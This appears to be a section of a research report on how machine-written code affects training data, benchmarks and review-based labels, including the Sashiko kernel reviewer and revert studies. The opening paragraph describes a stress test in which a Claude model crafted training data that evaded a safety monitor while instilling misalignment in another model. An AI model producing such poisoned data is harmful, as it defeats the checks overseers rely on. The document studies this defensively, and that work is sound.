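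Training data can also pass a safety screen because somebody designed it to. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes a stress test in which a Claude model produced training data that passed a safety monitor but still made a small research model misaligned. The monitor was similar to one of several defences that Anthropic uses, and Claude could practise against it. The experiment therefore shows what a determined attacker might achieve rather than the effect of ordinary machine-written code.

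Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking which model produced the data and testing that model directly for unwanted traits. For a corpus builder, this is one of the strongest reasons to keep authorship records for code that already passes its tests. If researchers later discover that one agent has a harmful habit, the builder can use those records to remove that agent's files and retrain, instead of having to find the files with a classifier.

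Researchers are also trying to detect the signals themselves. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes work that looks for them in a model's average internal response to a whole dataset. Another method compares models trained on different datasets for the same task and suppresses any trait that comes from only a minority of the datasets. This can keep the trait out of the final answers, but the affected models still learn it.

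### Whether public code is becoming more alike

If many developers use the same few agents, their code may come to share the names, comments and structures those agents use most. Training data drawn from that code would then contain fewer ways to solve each problem, even if every program were correct.

The evidence that shared models make code in unrelated projects more alike is mixed. *AI Code in the Wild* found nearly identical insecure templates in unrelated projects and attributed them to shared models, since the projects had no maintainers in common. The finding is consistent with that effect, but it relies on an error-prone detector, and people also copy insecure examples from tutorials.

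By contrast, the small differences that Mao and colleagues found between AI code and older human code suggest that developers use AI carefully in real projects. The developers' instructions and the agents' imitation of nearby files may also keep the AI code close to each project's existing style.

Machine-written code can match human code in average length and complexity and still be less varied. Suppose 1,000 developers each write a function that reads a date, and they choose 200 different names and 15 different structures. If an agent wrote all 1,000 versions instead, it might use only five names and two structures.

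The full version of The Stack v3 could help measure whether code is becoming less varied, because it keeps near-duplicate files and gives each group an identifier. Researchers could remove forks and third-party libraries, then count how often files from different years have near-duplicates in unrelated projects. They could also collect functions that do the same job and count how many different names developers gave them each year. Both tests would need comparison groups, because automatic formatters and popular libraries also make code more uniform. People may also adopt an agent's style in their own code, in which case removing machine-written files would not restore the lost variety.

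### Machine-written code in benchmarks

Benchmark builders often choose recent code so that the models they test can't have memorised it. *SWE-PRBench* (2026), a test of how well models review code, uses pull requests from the six months before its contents were fixed. It also favours less popular repositories, which are less likely to be in training sets, and excludes pull requests that closely resemble known benchmarks. It recommends that later tests use only changes merged after each model's training data ends.

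Recent code is also more likely to be machine-written. Agents started more than 40% of GitHub's pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*). A benchmark with 500 randomly chosen pull requests from that September would contain about 200 that agents had started. The share could be higher or lower if its builder selected for merged changes, tests or popular projects.

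Benchmark scores can be distorted when models wrote some of the code changes or review comments in the benchmark. If graders compare a model's answer with the merged patch, they may favour a model that writes like the agent that wrote the patch. If another model wrote the review comments, a high score for code review may partly measure agreement between models. And if most of the chosen changes are ones that agents completed successfully, the benchmark will contain too few of the problems that agents can't solve.

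Grading with tests makes style matter less, since any solution that passes counts, but an agent may have written the tests too and left out the same cases it forgot in its code. Older, human-written tasks avoid this, but models may have trained on them. To prevent that, *Priming Base Models* removes the SWE-bench repositories and their forks from its training data, along with files that contain solutions to three other benchmarks. This works only for benchmarks that already exist when someone builds the corpus.

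A benchmark builder can keep recent tasks, record what is known about the origin of each patch, test and comment, and report separate scores for marked and unmarked tasks. If one model does much better than other models only on tasks that its maker's agent completed, the benchmark probably overstates that model's ability. A small set of new tasks, with solutions and tests that people wrote under observation, would provide a cleaner comparison.

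## Using reviews and merges as training signals

Tests can't grade every code change, so builders of training data also use developers' responses to changes. A project's history shows which changes reviewers criticised or approved, which maintainers merged, and which somebody later undid. Builders have usually assumed that a person who knew the project made each of these decisions.

### From a review record to a label

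The simplest use is to train a model to imitate the record, for example by writing the comment that a reviewer left on a particular change. A model can also learn from preferences. If a reviewer sent back the first version of a change and approved the second, training can make the model favour code like the second. For reinforcement learning, a builder can train a separate reward model to predict whether a reviewer would approve a change, then use its predictions to score a coding model's attempts.

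| Event | Possible training use | What the builder assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Review comment | An example of good criticism, or the reason for an edit | The problem is real and worth fixing |
| Approval | A positive label for the change | The reviewer read the change and judged it correct |
| Merge | A positive label, or a reference solution | The project wanted the change |
| Accepted suggestion | A preference for the suggested code over the original | The author thought the suggestion was better |
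| Revert, a commit that undoes an earlier one | A negative label | The earlier change was faulty |

People have always broken these assumptions. Some reviewers approve a trusted colleague's work without reading it, and maintainers sometimes revert a sound change because it conflicts with another.

Agents also make review signals less reliable in other ways. An agent told to resolve every review comment may accept nearly every suggestion, including the bad ones. Discussion length also becomes a poor sign of how carefully people reviewed the code. Claude now writes roughly 90% of the code for Claude Code, and one pull request there went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026).

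If a model reviewed the change, a reward model trained on its approvals learns to predict the reviewer's judgements, including the mistaken ones. If the same model also wrote the change, the approval resembles the self-checks that Song and colleagues tested, in which a model judged its own programs.

Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, describes having Claude Code or Codex sort through batches of incoming pull requests, including those for popular open-source projects. A maintainer who works this way might approve a change largely on an agent's advice, while the public record names only the maintainer.

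### A thousand approvals

Suppose a builder collects 1,000 approved changes and labels them all good. People approved 600 and were right 90% of the time, while agents approved 400 and were right 75% of the time. A year later the builder collects another 1,000. Both groups are as accurate as before, but agents now approve 800 of the changes.

| | Approved by people | Approved by agents | Correct labels |
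|---|---|---|---|
| First collection | 600, of which 540 are good | 400, of which 300 are good | 84% |
| Second collection | 200, of which 180 are good | 800, of which 600 are good | 78% |

The number of wrong labels rises from 160 to 220, although no reviewer has become less careful.

If the record marks which approvals came from agents, the builder can check about 100 of those and about 100 of the rest. If one group is 90% accurate and the other 75%, this check has roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The builder can then predict the accuracy of each new collection by counting its approvals from each group, as long as each group's accuracy stays the same.

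Marks also let the builder treat a person's approval as a 90% chance that the change is good and an agent's as a 75% chance. The builder could also give agents' approvals less weight, but this helps less as human approvals become scarce. Halving the weight of agents' approvals would raise the accuracy of the second collection only from 78% to 80%.

Without marks, the builder sees 1,000 approvals both times. Checking 100 of them gives an estimate that could be off by seven or eight points in either direction, which is more than the six-point decline. The builder would need to check about 670 changes from each collection to have the same 80% chance of detecting the decline.

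The label's accuracy also depends on who wrote the changes. Suppose a reviewer approves 90% of good changes and 30% of bad ones. If 80% of the submitted changes are good, 92% of the approvals are right. If a careless agent joins the project and the share of good changes falls to 50%, only 75% of the approvals are right, even though the reviewer works as before. Someone building a training set who records only the reviewer, and not the author, would miss the cause of the drop.

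### How much reviewing machines now do

Gushchin and Brewer (2026) argue in *Lessons from building Sashiko, an agentic code review system* that reviewing code has always limited large open-source projects more than writing it has. Their employer, Google, built Sashiko to review Linux kernel patches. Gushchin (2026) announced it in March in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*.

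Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google unveils Sashiko AI review tool for Linux kernel* that by November, Sashiko covered over 100 of the kernel's mailing lists and was finishing roughly 1,200 reviews a day. The kernel accepts about 230 changes a day, or roughly one for every five Sashiko reviews. Sashiko emails its findings only to the 70 or so lists whose maintainers have asked for them. Posch reports that the kernel developer Jakub Kicinski also runs more than one leading model on each patch to filter out false findings.

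Companies sell similar services to other projects. GitHub Copilot's new Max tier has eight AI reviewers examine the same change and combines their findings into one review (Pogorelec, 2026, *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change*). In November, Anthropic released a test version of Claude Ship, a set of agents that review pull requests on GitHub (Smith, 2026, *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck*). These launches show that automated review is widely available, but they don't measure its share of all reviews.

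Automated review can also change who contributes. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Tunc, 2026) studied projects after GitHub introduced its Copilot reviewer in 2025. Pull requests rose sharply at first. Over time, people contributed less, but bots kept opening more pull requests than before. Maintainers handled people's pull requests faster than before, but took longer to review and merge those from bots. A model builder who treated a quick merge as a sign of quality would therefore favour human changes, perhaps for reasons unrelated to the code.

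In May 2026, Sashiko's output nearly became indistinguishable from a human label. When Sashiko found no problems in a patch, its bot replied with a Reviewed-by trailer, which kernel developers use to record a reviewer's opinion that a patch is fit for the kernel. Kozlowski (2026) objected in *Stop false review statements* that a tool can't hold an opinion. Guenter Roeck replied that no rule forbade it and that he trusted Sashiko's feedback "significantly more than human reviews".

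Jonathan Corbet, who wrote the definition of the Reviewed-by trailer, had meant it for people and suggested "Scanned-by" for tools. Jani Nikula explained that parts of the graphics subsystem require at least two people to be involved in each change, and Reviewed-by is one way to show this. Gushchin paused the trailers and agreed to Greg Kroah-Hartman's suggestion to use ordinary text that the kernel's software would not pick up. This preserves the meaning of Reviewed-by, but a dataset builder who searches only for trailers will miss Sashiko's reviews.

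### What automated reviewers find

*SWE-PRBench* measures how often a model finds the problems that people flagged in a pull request. In its trial, eight models received the changed lines from 100 pull requests, with a short summary. GPT-5.2 judged whether each model's comments matched the human ones. The models found between 21% and 31% of the human-flagged problems, according to the results table, although the lower figure in the abstract is 15%. Averaged over all the trial's settings, between 19% and 42% of their comments referred to code that wasn't there or made false claims.

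All eight models scored lower when they were also given related code and outlines of the tests. But the eight included older models such as GPT-4o, and none was given more than about 2,500 tokens per pull request. The results are therefore a poor guide to how well a current agent would do when it can search the whole repository.

In *ReviewBench*, Zhou and Carderera de Diego (2026) built GitHub's own, more recent benchmark from representative pull requests and used several sources to establish which problems were real. When Foma (2026), an AI agent that publishes notes on software, checked the leaderboard on 11 October, the top entry was a version of Copilot's reviewer. It found 26% of the confirmed problems, and 87.8% of what it reported was correct.

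Google tested Sashiko on nearly 1,000 old kernel bugs that had got past expert reviewers. Mitchell reports that it found 75.8% of them with the Gemini 4 Carbon model. According to Sashiko's documentation, an earlier version with Gemini 3.1 Pro found 53.6% of the bugs in a similar test. Sashiko runs up to seven sessions that each look for one class of problem, such as locking errors, then checks the suspected problems against the code.

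The documentation calls this "in some sense" better than human performance, since people had missed every bug in Google's test. The comparison is unfair to people because the test leaves out the bugs they caught. *SWE-PRBench* has the opposite limitation, as it counts only problems people noticed. A reviewer that finds different bugs than people do could do badly on *SWE-PRBench* and well on Google's test.

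Sashiko's two detection rates don't measure false alarms, and kernel developers disagree about how common these are. Kozlowski estimated that 80% to 90% of Sashiko's findings were false, while Roeck estimated that 80% to 90% were true. They work on different parts of the kernel, and neither gave a count.

Andrew Morton, who maintains the kernel's memory-management code, cited a hit rate of about 60% for Sashiko reviews. Lorenzo Stoakes pointed out that this was the share of reviews that found a real bug, not the share of comments that were right, according to *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026). A review that finds one real bug and raises four false alarms counts as a hit, but four of its five comments would be bad training examples.

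Sashiko's clean reviews may still be informative. Google tracked 21,500 merged commits and found that 0.9% of those with a clean review needed a follow-up fix within 60 days, compared with 7.6% of those that maintainers merged despite a critical warning. Simple patches may explain some of this difference, since they are more likely to get a clean review. Developers also know where to look for a bug after a warning, which could make a quick fix more likely.

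### Whether models favour code like their own

A reviewing model could favour its own code in two ways. It might rate its own style above an equally good alternative, or it might miss the same cases when reviewing the code that it missed when writing it. The second would do more damage to training data, because the approved code would be wrong.

There is some indirect evidence that models miss bugs that other models catch. 송 (2026) reports in *깃허브 코파일럿, AI 리뷰어 여럿이 코드 검토…모델 섞자 치명적 버그 66.2% 잡았다* that, with a budget of $3, Copilot's reviewers caught 66.2% of critical bugs when GitHub mixed models, up from 61.3%. This doesn't show that a model is especially lenient towards its own code.

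The grading in *SWE-PRBench* shows no strong bias towards models from the judge's own family. The judge was OpenAI's GPT-5.2, but the top four models came from Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral, and GPT-4o came fifth. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 re-judged 127 of the comments, it agreed with GPT-5.2 on 78.7%. The paper doesn't rule out a mild bias. Matching comments to human ones also leaves less room for the judge's preferences than deciding whether to approve a change.

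To test for favouritism, a builder can have two models, A and B, solve the same problems. The builder keeps the pairs in which both solutions pass the same hidden tests, removes any sign of which model wrote them, and has each model choose the better one. If A chooses its own solution 65% of the time and B chooses A's solution 45% of the time, the 20-point gap suggests that at least one of them favours its own work. Repeating the test with faulty solutions would show whether either model approves its own mistakes more readily than the other's.

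### Reverts and defects by author

Reverts and later bugs might seem to be training signals that don't depend on who approved a change. In a census of public repositories, Khosravani and Mockus compared commits they had traced to three agents with human commits in the same projects.

| Agent | Agent's commits later reverted | Human commits later reverted | Defect ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1.1% | 1.6% | 0.33 |
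| OpenHands | 1.38% | 1.03% | 0.38 |
| Aider | 0.17% | 0.90% | 0.56 |

The defect ratio is the agent's share of the commits that came just before a human bug fix to the same file, divided by its share of all the project's commits. If Claude Code made 30% of a project's commits, a ratio of 0.33 means that it made about 10% of the commits that came just before a bug fix.

Revert rates don't show that Claude Code and Aider write better code than people, partly because people give agents different work. About 55% of Claude Code's commit messages contained words associated with bug fixes, compared with 42% of human ones. If developers reverted 0.5% of bug fixes and 2% of other changes, whoever wrote them, Claude Code's revert rate would be about 1.2% and the human rate about 1.4%, even with no difference in quality.

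Revert rates also differ between projects. The human revert rate was 0.90% in the projects that used Aider and 1.6% in those that used Claude Code, a larger gap than the one between Claude Code and people. A neglected project may have a low revert rate because nobody is looking for faults. Some commits counted as human must also be unmarked machine-written code, including work that lost its mark in a squash merge.

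The defect ratio counts only fixes that people made, so it misses any bugs of its own that Claude Code repairs at a developer's request. Between 15% and 46% of the commits from after the study window were also missing from the archive, so the "previous" commit was often the wrong one. Khosravani and Mockus call the defect ratio their weakest evidence on quality.

When checked against a more precise method that traces individual lines, the method agreed on whether an agent or a person was responsible in 99% of 357 cases. But the more precise method attributed only 1.1% of the cases to an agent, so a method that always chose a person would have agreed with it just as often.

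### Which signals hold up without provenance

| Signal | Value when authors and reviewers are unknown | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | High | The code passes or fails whoever wrote it |
| Later defects | Fairly high, but slow to arrive | A fault is a fault whoever approved the code, but somebody has to find it |
| Reverts | Useful as a sign of bad code, weak otherwise | Most faulty changes never get a revert |
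| Review comments | Low to moderate | A builder can check a specific claim against the code, but many may be false alarms |
| Approvals, merges and accepted suggestions | Low | An agent may have made the decision, or a person may have followed its advice |
| Stars | Very low | People star whole projects, often before an agent has written the latest code |

Hidden tests, which neither the author nor the reviewer could see, still need some record of who or what wrote them, since one model may have written both the code and the tests. They also don't measure whether code is easy to read or suits the rest of a project. Human approvals remain some of the best evidence of those qualities, which makes it more important to know which approvals are human.

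A count of later defects depends on how hard people look for them. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* reports that BPF, a part of the Linux kernel that runs small programs, saw more AI-written fixes than bug reports. If agents start finding many old bugs, older code will appear to get worse even though nobody has changed it. Builders should compare changes of the same age that received the same scrutiny.

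A builder can run hidden tests on a small set of approved changes to measure how often each kind of reviewer is right, then use those rates to weight the approvals that no test covers. This could produce figures like the 90% and 75% in the example, but only if the record includes the reviewers' identities.

### What to record about each reviewer

*SWE-PRBench* stores the author, text and position of each human comment, whether it got a reply, how many people reviewed the change, and how many AI comments the filter removed. It identifies AI reviewers by known account names, name patterns such as "-bot", and formatting such as three or more headings in one comment. It drops a pull request if more than 30% of the comments appear to come from AI. A comment copied from a chatbot and posted as a plain paragraph would pass as human.

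A dataset meant for training needs a fuller record of each review:

- Whether a person, an agent or both made the decision, with "unknown" as a possible answer.
- The model, version and tool behind any agent, and the same details for the author of the change, so that a builder can find cases where a model reviewed its own work.
- What the reviewer could see, such as the changed lines, the whole repository or the test results.
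- Whether a person had read an AI review before deciding, because the two opinions are then no longer independent.
- The exact version of the code that the decision applied to.
- What happened to each comment, and whether a person or an agent decided to act on it or dismiss it.
- Any later fix or revert, and the date when the builder last checked for one.

Builders should keep AI reviews in separate fields instead of deleting them. A later builder could then measure how accurate a particular model's reviews were and change their weight without collecting the data again.
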